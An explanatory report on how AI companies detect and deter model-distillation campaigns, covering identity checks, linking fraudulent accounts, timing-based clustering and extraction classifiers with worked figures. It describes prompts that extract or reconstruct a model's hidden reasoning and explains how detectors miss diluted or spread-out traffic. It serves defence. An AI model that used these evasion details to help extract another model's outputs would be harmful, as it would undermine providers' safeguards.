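OpenAI introduced "Verified Organization" status in April 2025. Developers had to present a government identity document from a supported country to use advanced models and some other features, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). Those features included summaries of a model's reasoning.

At first, OpenAI let one document verify one organisation every 90 days. One person could therefore verify about four organisations a year, enough to replace some of those that OpenAI banned, so Huxiu overstated the rule's effect in saying that it completely prevented the bulk resale of accounts. OpenAI now lets each person verify only one account or organisation, and may block access after repeated attempts. Depending on the product, it asks for identity verification, business verification or both. Customers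 who fail verification keep the access they already had.

Anthropic began checking identities in April 2026, when it asked some Claude users for a document and camera access. The company said the checks were "for a few use cases". Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* noted that it did not specify these at the time. A revised privacy policy followed on July 8, covering identity documents, selfies and "facial geometry templates", which are measurements of the face that software can compare. A spokesperson said the change concerned a small subset of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and would give them a way to appeal, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026).

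Anthropic's help page *Identity verification on Claude* now describes a wider scope. Anthropic may ask users to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities, during routine "platform integrity checks", or for other safety and legal reasons. The policy revised in July did not apply to Team, Enterprise and API customers, according to Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use*, but the help page has since added business verification. These statements don't show how likely a new API customer is to face a check.

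Neither company reports how many distillers its checks have stopped. OpenAI says people associated with Moonshot ran their campaign against its hidden reasoning in July 2026, when it had already required verification for over a year. The checks may still have made that campaign smaller or more expensive. In its November account of how it combats distillation, OpenAI summarises its approach as adversarial testing, model training, classifiers, API-level protections and investigations. It does not list identity checks separately, though they could fall under API-level protections.

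### Checking everyone or checking at a trigger

Both companies let most people sign up without a document, but may ask for one later if the customer wants a particular feature, such as a stronger model, or if the account looks suspicious. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, subscriptions with unusually heavy use for their price, and traffic on the scale of a large company. A provider could ask for identification when it sees any of these.

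An example with assumed figures shows how much depends on which accounts are checked. A provider gets 1,000,000 new accounts in a month, 2,000 of them from distillers. Each check takes five minutes. Among honest customers, 5 percent fail or give up. Among the distillers' accounts, 70 percent fail and the rest pass with somebody else's help. Ten percent of honest customers and all the distillers want the strongest model. A detector of suspicious behaviour flags 60 percent of the distillers' accounts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the honest ones.

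| Who must verify | Checks | Time spent | Honest customers who fail or give up | Distillers' accounts stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, at sign-up | 1,000,000 | about 83,000 hours | 49,900 | 1,400 |
| Anyone who wants the strongest model | 101,800 | about 8,500 hours | 4,990 | 1,400 |
| Accounts flagged as suspicious | 11,180 | about 930 hours | 499 | 840 |

Checking every customer stops no more distillers than checking only those who want the strongest model, and it turns away ten times as many honest customers. When only the strongest model requires a check, the 4,990 honest people who fail it can still use the weaker models. Distillers can too, which matters if the weaker models are worth copying.

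Checking identity only after suspicious behaviour spares nearly all customers the check, but the provider acts late. If each of the 1,200 flagged distiller accounts had sent 1,000 requests before the check, the distillers would already hold 1.2 million answers. About 89 percent of the people checked would still be honest, because honest customers far outnumber distillers. A detector based on volume might also catch fewer than 60 percent of distiller accounts, because the average account in the Moonshot relay sent only about six requests a day.

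The result depends most on the assumption that 70 percent of the distillers' accounts fail the checks. If operators find enough willing helpers to get 90 percent of their accounts through, universal checks stop 200 accounts and still turn away 49,900 honest customers.

On these figures, tying the check to the strongest model looks like the best compromise, and OpenAI has done roughly that since 2025. But a provider that knows little about most of its customers can struggle to block a particular group of them at short notice. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign users from Anthropic's most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not immediately verify who its users were, so it withdrew both models for everyone, according to Techzine. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

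### Hired identities, front companies and cloud customers

Soon after OpenAI introduced its check, a developer called it invasive and useless in a post on the company's forum, *OpenAI - We need to talk about org verification*. The developer argued that a distiller could pay other people to verify, or use accounts and keys stolen from verified customers. Both objections are sound as far as they go. Better forgery detection wouldn't stop a hired helper, who presents a real document and a real face, and a stolen key comes with its owner's verified status.

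Identity checks still have some value when an operator recruits people to pass them. Recruiting a helper costs money, and the helper may reveal the scheme, sell the same identity twice or try to take the account back. If each person may verify only one account, the operator also needs a new helper after every ban. How much this adds to the operator's costs depends on what helpers charge, which is probably little in many countries.

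Bans after verification do not always keep users out. One Russian executive told Kommersant that an employee who lost access to Claude registered a new account and kept working. The executive had a basic account and had kept his access without ever submitting documents. When a provider checks only some accounts, a banned user can open a new one that may not be checked.

Genuine companies are harder to screen than fake ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* cites Financial Times reporting on a growing number of Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore used to get around controls and acquire American technology. Anthropic can apply its ownership rule to such a subsidiary if it can trace the parent. The rule would not cover an independent Singaporean firm with local owners that collects Claude's answers under contract for a Chinese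 client. The firm's registration, directors and shareholders would all be genuine, and only its use of the account would break the rules.

Customers of a cloud platform prove their identity to the platform, which decides what proof to require. A strict check on Anthropic's own website therefore does little to stop a distiller who gets access through a platform with looser checks. Anthropic could require the platforms to apply the same checks, but they would have to do the work and might lose customers to a rival platform.

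An identity check can help the provider even after an operator evades it. CNAS counts evading identity and geographic controls as unauthorised access. Someone who had another person verify the account cannot easily claim to have misunderstood the terms of use.

### Privacy and people without the right papers

Identity checks create records that thieves may want to steal, and customers can't replace their faces as they would a stolen password. Some jurisdictions treat facial geometry templates as biometric data, according to Techzine. Claude users objected as soon as the first verification prompts appeared, and one wrote that "we are living in 1984". Others criticised Persona, which runs Anthropic's identity checks, for its data retention rules and its ties to the investor Peter Thiel, who has also invested in Anthropic.

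In reply to these concerns, Anthropic says it asks for the minimum needed, does not train models on the data and does not share it for marketing. Persona holds the documents and selfies, and Anthropic looks at them only when necessary, for instance to review an appeal. The contract limits Persona to verification and fraud prevention. Anthropic makes an exception for valid legal demands. These promises restrict what the two companies may do with the files, but the files could still be stolen.

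Geudens (2026), in *How KYC and AML laws fuel identity theft in the AI age*, illustrates the danger with a breach in Belgium in November 2026. An attacker got into a central server belonging to a contractor for municipal recycling centres and took the personal data of about 1.2 million people in 82 municipalities. The breach shows how much a thief can gain from one supplier with many clients, such as Persona. It is not evidence about Persona's own security, because the contractor was not an identity-checking company. Persona has also handled OpenAI's organisation checks, according to a reply in the forum thread *Organization could not be verified*.

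Providers can make identity checks less risky by receiving less personal data. According to Huxiu, when OpenAI's software mistakes an adult for a minor and the adult proves their age with a document, OpenAI learns only that the person is an adult. A check against distillers could similarly give the provider only a confirmation that the person passed and a code that stays the same for each person. The provider could then limit each person to one account without seeing their passport. The verification company would still have to handle the document, at least briefly.

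Some honest customers cannot pass these checks. Both companies require a physical document and refuse digital identity cards, temporary paper ones and student cards. In the same forum thread, a customer paying OpenAI $200 reported failing even with a passport, a driving licence and a national identity card, apparently because the verification link kept expiring.

In October 2026 several holders of Russian passports said that Anthropic had banned them right after they verified their identity. One said he lived on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers Claude, and used Claude Code for work, according to The Insider's *Пользователи чат-бота Claude сообщили о блокировках своих аккаунтов после верификации*. Anthropic had charged him for another month two days earlier. Nobody outside Anthropic has confirmed the reason for the bans. An outright ban on Russian documents seems unlikely,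 because other users passed with Russian driving licences, according to UA.News' *Claude began requiring passports from users in Russia and blocking their accounts*. Anthropic may instead have banned these users for opening their accounts in Russia, since it has listed sign-up from an unsupported location among its grounds for a ban, though that would still be unfair to someone who has since moved.

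If customers fail the identity check, Anthropic tells them to try again with a better photograph or another document. Those who still cannot pass can fill in a form. Banned customers can appeal to Anthropic's safety staff, although some of the banned Russians said their appeals had failed. OpenAI does not let staff override a result or explain an individual decision, and customers can retry or appeal only if the notice they received or the product itself offers that option.

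## Linking accounts that belong to one operator

Most AI accounts have never gone through an identity check, and operators can hire people to pass one. A provider therefore has to use the accounts' behaviour and shared details to infer whether 5,000 small customers are really one large customer. Limits on single accounts do little against an operator who has thousands, but if the provider recognises the accounts as one cluster, it can make them share a single customer's allowance.

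Computer scientists call such accounts Sybils. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2014) defines them as fake identities that a single malicious user creates to gain unfair power or resources. John Douceur of Microsoft Research described the problem in 2002 and concluded that a system can almost never rule Sybils out unless a central authority vouches for identities. An AI provider could act as that authority by checking everyone's identity, but this would place a considerable burden on honest customers. Linking requires nothing from customers, but it gives only a probability that accounts share an operator, and the provider may penalise a customer it puts in the wrong cluster for somebody else's conduct.

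### What the signals can show

Anthropic says the accounts in the DeepSeek campaign shared payment methods, sent identical patterns of requests and coordinated their timing. It took this as a sign of load balancing, the spreading of requests that resellers' gateways also do. Anthropic traced campaigns to particular companies using network addresses and request metadata, which can also link accounts to each other. According to OKDiario, OpenAI also looks for coordinated campaigns using signals from both requests and accounts.

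A shared payment card is strong evidence that accounts belong to one operator, because strangers seldom pay with the same card. The usual innocent explanation is an employer or university that pays for many people. Different cards are much weaker evidence that accounts are unrelated, since an operator with a supply of stolen cards can use a new one for each account.

A shared network address may mean that one server controls several accounts, but it is weaker evidence when many other people use the address. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, looked at one day of Facebook logins and found that most addresses had fewer than 100 users, while a few had more than 100,000. Sharing one of those few addresses is almost no evidence that two accounts belong to the same operator. The provider can also check whether two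 accounts connect from the same hosting company, but this is weaker evidence because many legitimate businesses run their software on Amazon's servers.

Request metadata is information a customer's software sends with the prompt, such as the software's version, its language setting or a label for the user. It can distinguish two programs that share an address, and occasionally it identifies a person, as when Anthropic used it to trace accounts to DeepSeek researchers. Much of it may be false, though, because it comes from the customer's own software.

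Accounts that start, pause and stop together may be controlled by the same program. People in one time zone also start and stop together, so the provider has to look for timing that matches more closely than shared working hours would explain.

A provider can compare prompts to see whether two accounts use the same template with different details filled in. A rare template on hundreds of accounts suggests the same author or software. But a coding tool may put the same long instructions in front of every user's request. The provider has to recognise and ignore that text, or everyone who uses the tool will appear to be one customer.

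Cao and colleagues concluded that the email domain alone was not a reliable sign of a malicious account, because most of the malicious accounts they had found used addresses from five providers, including Yahoo, Hotmail and Gmail.

### Scoring a pair of accounts

Linking accounts is similar to an older problem in statistics, deciding whether two records describe the same person, such as a hospital's and a tax office's records for a J. Smith. According to LIMSWiki's *Record linkage*, Howard Newcombe laid the foundations of a probabilistic method in 1959, giving more weight to agreement on rarer values, and Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter formalised it in 1969. The same method works for accounts if a "match" means that two accounts have the same operator.

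Each signal needs two probabilities. The first, m, is the chance that two accounts of one operator agree on the signal. The second, u, is the chance that two unrelated accounts agree on it. When a pair of accounts agrees on several signals, its score is

W = Σ log₂(m / u)

with one term for each signal. Every additional point doubles the odds that the accounts belong together. If the two accounts disagree on a signal, the term becomes log₂((1 − m) / (1 − u)), which is normally negative. A signal that the provider cannot observe contributes nothing.

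The score has to be set against how rare matches are in the first place. Documentation by MoJ Analytical Services, a data team at the UK Ministry of Justice, does this by adding a prior weight, log₂(λ / (1 − λ)), where λ is the probability that two random records match. In terms of odds,

posterior odds = prior odds × 2^W

Suppose that two accounts agree on three signals, with these invented probabilities:

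| Signal | m | u | m / u | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same payment card | 0.4 | 0.0001 | 4,000 | 12.0 |
| Same hosting provider | 0.6 | 0.05 | 12 | 3.6 |
| Same prompt template | 0.5 | 0.002 | 250 | 8.0 |
| All three | | | 12,000,000 | 23.5 |

The provider has a million accounts, and one operator holds 1,000 of them. These accounts form about 500 billion pairs, of which 499,500 belong to the operator, so the prior odds that a random pair belongs to the operator are about one in a million. Multiplying those odds by a likelihood ratio of 12 million gives posterior odds of about 12 to 1, or a probability of 92 percent.

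About 60,000 of the operator's 499,500 account pairs (12 percent) agree on all three signals. Only one in 100 million unrelated pairs does, but that rate still produces about 5,000 coincidental matches among 500 billion pairs.

Without the card, the likelihood ratio falls to 3,000 and the posterior odds to about 0.003 to 1. About 150,000 of the operator's pairs share a hosting provider and a template, but so do 50 million unrelated pairs. A match on both signals is therefore nearly worthless on its own at this scale, even though it looks suspicious. If both cards are visible and they differ, the odds drop a little further, to 0.0018 to 1.

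The provider can estimate u from random pairs of accounts, since almost all of these pairs are unrelated. Estimating m is harder, because it requires pairs that are known to share an operator. The provider can take these from networks it has already caught, but their operators may have been more careless than the ones it hasn't caught.

*Using the EM Algorithm for Weight Computation in the Fellegi-Sunter Model* (Winkler, 2000), a US Census Bureau report, describes a way to estimate m and u without known matches. The algorithm starts with guesses for m and u and uses them to estimate how likely each pair is to match. It then recalculates m and u from those estimates, and repeats both steps until the values settle. When real matches are one in a million, however, the final values could describe a more common kind of pair, such as colleagues at the same company.

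Adding the weights is correct only if the signals are independent, both among pairs of accounts with one operator and among unrelated pairs, and often they aren't. For example, Resnick (2017), in *The Estimation of Match Validity under the Fellegi-Sunter Paradigm*, notes that two different people with the same first name are more likely than chance to share a last name too, because name frequencies vary by ethnicity.

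Accounts have the same problem. Two strangers who follow the same online guide may copy its prompt template and choose the hosting company it recommends. Suppose half of the unrelated pairs that share a template also share a host, rather than the 5 percent assumed in the table. Once the provider has counted the template, the shared host multiplies the odds by only 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2, instead of 12. The posterior odds fall from 12:1 to 1.2:1, so a provider that simply added the weights would be confident that one operator held both accounts when the odds were nearly even. It can avoid this by treating the template and host as one combined signal and estimating m and u for the combination.

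### From pairs to clusters

Before scoring, a provider would narrow the 500 billion pairs to a set of candidates, usually accounts that share at least one feature, such as an address or a card. If a million accounts fall into 20,000 groups of 50, comparing accounts only within their groups leaves 24.5 million pairs, about one in 20,000 of the original. However, the provider then never compares two accounts that share none of the chosen features. If it raises the prior odds because pairs that share an address are more likely than random pairs to have one operator, it cannot also add a weight for the address, because that would count the same evidence twice.

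Fellegi and Sunter used two thresholds for the score. A pair above the upper one counts as a match, a pair below the lower one does not, and a person examines the pairs in between. According to LIMSWiki, they showed that this rule leaves the fewest pairs to examine for any chosen limits on false matches and missed matches. If a provider set its thresholds at odds of 100 to 1 and 1 to 1, the about 65,000 pairs in the example, at 12 to 1, would go to a reviewer. That is too many to read one by one, so it makes sense to join the pairs into groups first and review the groups.

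The simplest way to group accounts is to draw a line between any two that score above the threshold and call everything connected by lines a cluster. Accounts A and C end up together if both have a line to B, even if they have nothing in common. Statisticians call this single-linkage clustering. It runs quickly on very large numbers of accounts, which is why Cao and colleagues chose it for Facebook.

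Clustering also removes many of the errors made when matching pairs of accounts. If the provider links each of the 65,000 pairs, about 5,000 links are wrong. Only about ten of these connect another customer to one of the operator's accounts, because most possible pairs of unrelated accounts do not involve the operator. The other wrong links mostly form isolated pairs scattered among a million accounts. Ignoring small clusters discards nearly all of them and leaves perhaps ten innocent customers attached to the operator's accounts. Facebook's security team set such a limit at 200 accounts after finding that nearly every account in larger clusters was malicious.

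A reviewer or a second program then examines each cluster as a whole. *Detecting Clusters of Fake Accounts in Online Social Networks* describes a machine-learning system that does this for accounts registered by the same actor. The system judges the entire cluster because any one fake account may look legitimate, with a real-sounding name and a believable profile. Similarly, 400 new AI customers who sign up on the same afternoon and send their first request after exactly the same delay would deserve a closer look, even if each account looks ordinary on its own.

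Reviewers also have to judge how likely a coincidence would be between unrelated accounts, which is u in the pair score. OpenAI gives an example from an investigation of influence operations on X, in which accounts from two separate clusters had quoted the same post by an unrelated user within a few hours of each other. The investigators looked at everyone else who had quoted the post and found that all of those accounts appeared fake too. If hundreds of ordinary users had also quoted it, the coincidence would have meant little.

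### Grouping accounts by synchronised actions

Facebook used timing on a large scale in SynchroTrap, a system that Cao and colleagues built and tested on Facebook and Instagram. They had noticed that malicious accounts tend to act at about the same time, and suggested that this is because spammers have a limited number of machines and often sell their services with a deadline, such as a certain number of "likes" within a certain number of days. A distiller who needs data for a training run probably faces similar economic constraints.

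SynchroTrap records each action as an account, a time and a "constraint object", meaning something the attacker cannot easily vary. For logins and photo uploads, this was the network address. For page likes, app installations and Instagram follows, it was the page, app or person the attacker wanted to promote. Two actions match if they involve the same object and happen within a set time, such as one hour, of each other.

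The system then measures how much of two accounts' activity matches. It uses the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of matched actions divided by the total number of distinct actions:

similarity = matched / (actions of A + actions of B − matched)

If account A uploads 10 photos from an address in a week, account B uploads 12 from the same address and 8 of them match, the similarity is 8 / (10 + 12 − 8), or 0.57. SynchroTrap links two accounts if their similarity is above a threshold, then uses single linkage, which puts accounts connected by a chain of links in the same cluster. Facebook kept its thresholds confidential.

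In August 2013 SynchroTrap detected 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts. Facebook already had other detectors for page likes, Instagram follows and logins, but those detectors had missed 1.63 million of the 1.88 million accounts that SynchroTrap found in these three areas. Facebook's security staff inspected random samples and confirmed that between 99 and 100 percent of the sampled accounts were malicious, depending on the type of activity.

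If the sample was representative, a precision of 99 percent means that about 7,300 of the 730,000 accounts SynchroTrap flagged for page likes were innocent. Facebook could tolerate these mistakes more easily because it often responded with a CAPTCHA, a small puzzle that a real user can solve. The test also could not measure how many malicious accounts SynchroTrap had missed, because nobody had a complete list of them.

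The researchers claim that SynchroTrap limits the damage even from an attacker with unlimited accounts, since too many accounts at one address would start to overlap in time. Their proof bounds the number of active accounts per address by the number of ways to choose half of the time windows in the detection period. In the paper's example, a week divided into hours, there are 168 windows and the bound is more than 10⁴⁹ accounts. The true limit must be far lower if the system flags accounts for even a modest overlap, but the paper does not calculate it. In practice, the financial cost of spreading actions over more time or more addresses discourages attackers.

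An AI provider could use the network address as the constraint object, as Facebook did for logins. Finding an equivalent of the promoted page is harder, because every customer sends requests to the same few models and the choice of model therefore distinguishes almost nobody. A prompt template or a narrow subject could serve as the equivalent if few legitimate customers share it.

Timing is also less distinctive for AI requests than for photo uploads. A coding agent can send requests all day, so two programmers who each use one from the same office will match in nearly every hour, and their similarity may approach 1. SynchroTrap would then group hundreds of colleagues' accounts into one cluster. Facebook's precision figures are therefore weak evidence of how well the method would work on coding traffic. A shorter time window would help but would miss accounts that an operator runs one after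 another.

### Strangers in one cluster

The wrong lines in the invented example fell at random, so the size limit could remove most of them, but real coincidences tend to occur in groups. Students on one course share a university network, work on the same assignment and paste the same question into the model on the same evening. A few hundred of them would exceed a 200-account limit.

One account can also join two large clusters. Suppose a university pays for 400 student accounts with one card, and a reseller runs 600 fraudulent accounts. The reseller steals one student's API key and adds it to its pool. That student's account now shares a card with 399 classmates, and a server and templates with the reseller's 600 accounts. Single linkage puts all 1,000 accounts in one cluster, even though each link is justified.

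A reviewer could spot two groups joined by a single account by removing accounts from the cluster one at a time to see whether it splits. If removing one account leaves groups of 399 and 600, the reviewer should examine them separately. They will probably differ in account age, payment and hours of use. A provider can also require an account to have links to several members before it joins a cluster, but that rule will leave out some of the operator's accounts.

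When SynchroTrap flagged an account, Facebook cancelled only the actions that matched an action by every other account in its cluster. This was meant to spare anything the real owner of a stolen account had done. An AI provider could similarly try to separate a thief's use of a stolen API key from the owner's, though both may be requesting code.

When a reseller runs a group of accounts, the provider may correctly link them to one operator but wrongly assume that the requests come from one customer. Reviewers can spot this by looking for variety within individual accounts. An account that handles a Portuguese translation, a chemistry exercise and three unrelated programming projects in the same hour is probably serving several people. The provider then has to sort the individual requests before it can decide which of them serve extraction.

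The July 2026 campaign against OpenAI's hidden reasoning shows how much the size of a cluster of linked accounts depends on the signal used to define it. According to The Tribune, OpenAI saw 16,000 requests with a particular extraction pattern on July 24 and 25, from more than 4,000 users, or at most four requests per user on average. Further investigation found related prompt patterns across more than 15,000 users, nearly four times as many.

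A shared prompt pattern shows that people are using the same method, but they may have learned it from one another. OpenAI was unsure whether a single actor was behind all the activity, and attributed only a core cluster to individuals associated with Moonshot. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the attribution. Tom's Hardware reports that the company also did not say how many of the users had links to Moonshot.

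A cluster based only on the prompt pattern could have included innocent security researchers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the earliest activity to the first week of July. Tom's Hardware reports that independent researchers tested related attacks on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July and then reported them to the companies. A reviewer would therefore check whether the accounts also share payment details, servers or metadata. If they fall into several groups that share only the prompt pattern, the provider is probably looking at several operators.

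### One operator in several clusters

The opposite error splits one operator's accounts into clusters that look unrelated. This could happen even in the invented example if the operator paid for 500 accounts with one card, 350 with a second and 150 with a third. Two of its accounts would then share a card about 40 percent of the time, as the table assumes. Pairs with the same card have odds of 12 to 1, but pairs with different cards have odds of only 0.0018 to 1, so the provider would find three clusters. It would miss the smallest because 150 accounts is below Facebook's limit of 200.

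Anthropic reports that Moonshot used hundreds of fraudulent accounts across several access routes, and that the mix of account types made the campaign harder to recognise as one operation. A cloud platform may hide a customer's payment card and network address from the model provider, so the provider lacks most of the signals it would use to link that customer to a subscriber.

When a provider can't see an account's payment card, it should leave the card out of the comparison. Treating it as a different card counts against a match and makes the split worse. But the odds without a card were only 0.003 to 1 in the example, so the provider needs other evidence that remains visible when the route changes. The prompt is always visible, and some metadata may be too, as it was in Moonshot's case.

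A reviewer who suspects that one operator has split its traffic between clusters of accounts can watch what happens when the provider closes one cluster. If another grows by about the same amount within hours, the operator may have moved its traffic there. The closed cluster might instead have belonged to a reseller whose ordinary customers went to a competitor, so the reviewer should check whether the same unusual templates reappear in the second cluster. The reviewer can also compare clusters after a new model is released, since a distiller may switch to it at once, as MiniMax did. Two clusters are more likely to belong to one operator if they switch the same proportion of their traffic in the same hour than if both merely try the new model.

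The prompts may also show that the clusters are connected. An operator with a long list of tasks has no reason to pay for the same answer twice, so it might split the list between them. The two sets of prompts would then share a style and a subject but hardly overlap, whereas two independent developers working on that subject would probably repeat some of each other's questions.

Some splits occur because an operator divides its requests between providers, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, so no single company has all the accounts. Other companies helped confirm some of Anthropic's February attributions, and OKDiario reports that OpenAI shares indicators with other model providers once it has confirmed a violation. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI also worked with outside services whose systems had carried some of the July traffic. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale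 AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the three agencies recommend more sharing of this kind. Sharing an indicator can also spread a mistake, because a provider that receives the address of a busy university network may not know who else uses it.

Providers also need to link new accounts to banned ones when an operator returns. SynchroTrap saves the addresses, browser details and cookies of the groups it finds, so that faster detectors can recognise later attacks. An AI provider that does this has to keep payment and network data on people who are no longer its customers, including some it banned by mistake. If those people open new accounts, the stored data will link them to the old cluster again.

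## Classifying traffic as extraction

Account linking can show that 400 accounts probably have one operator, but that operator may be a university, a software company or a distiller. An extraction classifier is meant to distinguish these kinds of operator by scoring what the accounts request and how they use the model.

### Requests, accounts and clusters

A classifier can score a single request quickly enough to block it before the model answers. This works best when the request itself is improper, such as a demand that the model print its hidden reasoning. Scoring an account's history lets the classifier also consider the volume of requests, how repetitive they are and how they change over time. Scoring a cluster of linked accounts brings together work that an operator has divided into small shares among them.

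A consultant who wanted better answers might also write the data-analyst prompt that Anthropic published, so a reviewer can learn more from a cluster of accounts than from one. Suppose 300 accounts each send 100 variations of the prompt, or 30,000 in total. Any one account looks like a customer who wanted 100 analyses, but a reviewer who examines the whole cluster will see 300 supposedly unrelated customers sending nearly identical instructions that target the same skill.

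A company that sells data-analysis software would also send the same instruction 30,000 times, but normally through an account in its own name. Repetition alone is therefore weak evidence of extraction. It is much stronger evidence when someone has spread the requests across accounts that appear unrelated.

### Signs in the text

Anthropic names three hallmarks of extraction: a huge volume of requests in a few areas, highly repetitive structure, and content that closely matches what is most valuable for training. However, the requests are not always concentrated in a few areas. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that covered a wide variety of tasks but shared an instruction that the model's "thinking content" must be in the user's language. Google inferred that someone wanted to reproduce its model's reasoning in languages other than English.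 A detector could have caught this campaign by looking for repeated instructions, but not by measuring only how narrow the topics were. Google says its systems recognised the campaign in real time, but gives no error rates.

Some prompts try to make the model reveal its hidden reasoning trace. DeepSeek's prompts instead asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind an answer it had already completed and write it out step by step. This reconstruction may differ from the original trace, but it is still usable as training text. A filter that looks only for requests for the hidden trace could miss such prompts. Anthropic says it has built detection for this kind of request.

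A distiller who uses the model as a grader for reinforcement learning may send 16 of the student model's answers to one question with the same rubric, then 16 answers to the next question. A schoolteacher marking 30 essays on one question produces a similar pattern, but will probably stop after a class or two.

### Signs in the usage

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend three signals that don't require reading prompts. One is the ratio of a subscription's usage to its price. It will tend to be high when a team of developers shares the subscription, but also when a single programmer runs coding agents all day.

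The agencies also suggest watching for new accounts that reach their maximum usage immediately. People usually need time to find uses for a new product, while a script can start at full speed. But a software firm that moves its existing product from another provider's model can too.

Their third signal is traffic on the scale of a large company from an account registered as an individual's. An operator can avoid it by spreading the traffic across more accounts. In Alibaba's spring campaign, for example, only the cluster's combined traffic would have looked unusual. These signals probably work best against shared subscriptions and hurried operators. The average account in the Moonshot relay would have triggered none of them.

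### Labels and their bias

To train a classifier, the provider needs examples of extraction and of ordinary use. Confirmed campaigns are the obvious source of extraction examples, and a sample of other traffic can represent ordinary use. The independent researcher Khilar (2026) notes in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* that providers have not published how their detectors work.

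Testing a classifier on confirmed campaigns can overstate its detection rate, because they include only the campaigns that somebody caught. Suppose 200 campaigns are running, of which 80 use repetitive templates and 120 relay real customers' questions. The provider has confirmed all 80 templated campaigns but only 20 of the relays. It trains a classifier that recognises 95 percent of templated campaigns and 10 percent of relays. The classifier would find 78 of the 100 confirmed campaigns, or 78 percent, but only 88 of all 200, or 44 percent.

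The sample of ordinary use includes traffic from undetected extraction campaigns, so the classifier learns to treat that traffic as normal.

Testers can supply examples of methods that no known operator has used. Anthropic had internal and external teams attack its filters and then fixed the weaknesses they found, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*. Such testing helps most against attempts to obtain hidden reasoning, because a tester can see whether the attack worked. It helps less against relays, because relayed questions are ordinary ones and there is no safeguard for a tester to bypass.

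### Input classifiers, output classifiers and thresholds

An input classifier reads the request. If it blocks the request, the distiller gets no answer and the provider saves the computation needed to generate one. An output classifier reads what the model has written and can catch hidden reasoning that leaks in response to an innocent-looking prompt. The provider has to hold the text back until the check finishes, which may delay the answer. Neither classifier can do much about ordinary questions and answers, because the text is the same whether or not the customer uses it to train a model.

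OpenAI uses both input and output classifiers, according to OKDiario's account of the company's November 2026 post. The input classifiers detect extraction attempts. The output classifiers check the model's answers and the data it passes to other tools, since reasoning could leak there without appearing in the chat. OpenAI also trains the model to recognise and refuse attempts to extract its reasoning, while still explaining its answers to people who ask legitimately. These defences act on each request, separately from the company's search for coordinated campaigns. OpenAI says the updated safeguards are closer to those it uses for biology and cybersecurity.

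Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) announced new methods in October, which include a two-stage classifier according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Anthropic had earlier explained the advantage of two stages for stopping jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules). In Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, a classifier that takes little compute screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate classifier. More false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because it does not refuse anyone.

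Suppose, for illustration, that the first stage flags 5 percent of harmless requests and the second wrongly confirms 1 percent of those. The system then blocks only 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.05 percent, of harmless requests, and the second classifier, which takes more compute, runs on only about one request in 20. Detection also falls, because both stages must flag a request before the system blocks it. If the first stage catches 95 percent of extraction requests and the second confirms 95 percent of those, the system catches about 90 percent.

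A classifier's score becomes a decision only when the provider sets a threshold. If a wrongful flag costs F, a missed distiller costs M and the classifier puts the probability of extraction at p, flagging is worthwhile when

p > F / (F + M)

If a wrongful ban does nine times as much harm as leaving a distiller's account open, the provider should ban an account only when the probability that it belongs to a distiller is above 90 percent. Asking for identification does less harm to an honest customer, so the provider can do it at a lower probability. Weighing these harms is partly a matter of judgement. As Toner told the Senate, AI companies have to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use.

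### From PRADA to traffic windows

Researchers were testing streams of queries for signs of extraction before chatbots became popular. PRADA, an influential method that Mika Juuti and colleagues published in 2019, was designed for image classifiers and examines each customer's queries separately. It measures how far each new image is from the most similar earlier one and checks whether those distances follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. An attacker who makes new images by slightly altering old ones produces too many small distances, which distorts the curve.

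The method does not carry over well to text. When Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) tested it on language queries in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, it flagged 51.6 percent of honest users and 49.0 percent of attackers, so it could not tell them apart.

Liu and colleagues' own detector examines a "window" of queries, which can come from one account or many. A small language model turns each query into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that queries with similar meanings have similar numbers. The detector then compares the window with a reference set of honest queries. Its measure, maximum mean discrepancy or MMD, is

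MMD² = S(window, window) + S(reference, reference) − 2 × S(window, reference)

where S is the average similarity between two queries, one taken from each of the named sets. Suppose honest queries have an average similarity of 0.3 to one another. A window of honest queries gives 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.6 = 0. A distiller's queries might have a similarity of 0.8 to one another and only 0.2 to honest ones, which gives 0.8 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.7.

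The researchers set the threshold by repeatedly comparing two batches of honest queries and taking the value that 95 percent of the comparisons stayed below. This method needs no examples of extraction, so it avoids the bias that comes from relying on confirmed campaigns. In tests on 14 combinations of attack and honest traffic, with 1,500 queries per window, the detector wrongly flagged 0.3 percent of honest windows and caught every window that consisted entirely of attack queries.

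Dilution makes extraction much harder to detect. If only a fraction ρ of the window comes from a distiller and the rest resembles the reference, the expected MMD² shrinks to ρ² times its full value. At 5 percent, the 0.7 in the example falls to 0.00175, which chance differences between batches can easily hide. The detector caught 93.7 percent of windows when attacks made up 10 percent of the queries, but only 59.0 percent when they made up 5 percent. Smaller windows also make detection harder. In a separate test on five of the combinations, again with 5 percent attack queries, the detector caught 74.4 percent of windows containing 1,500 queries and 1.2 percent of those containing 100.

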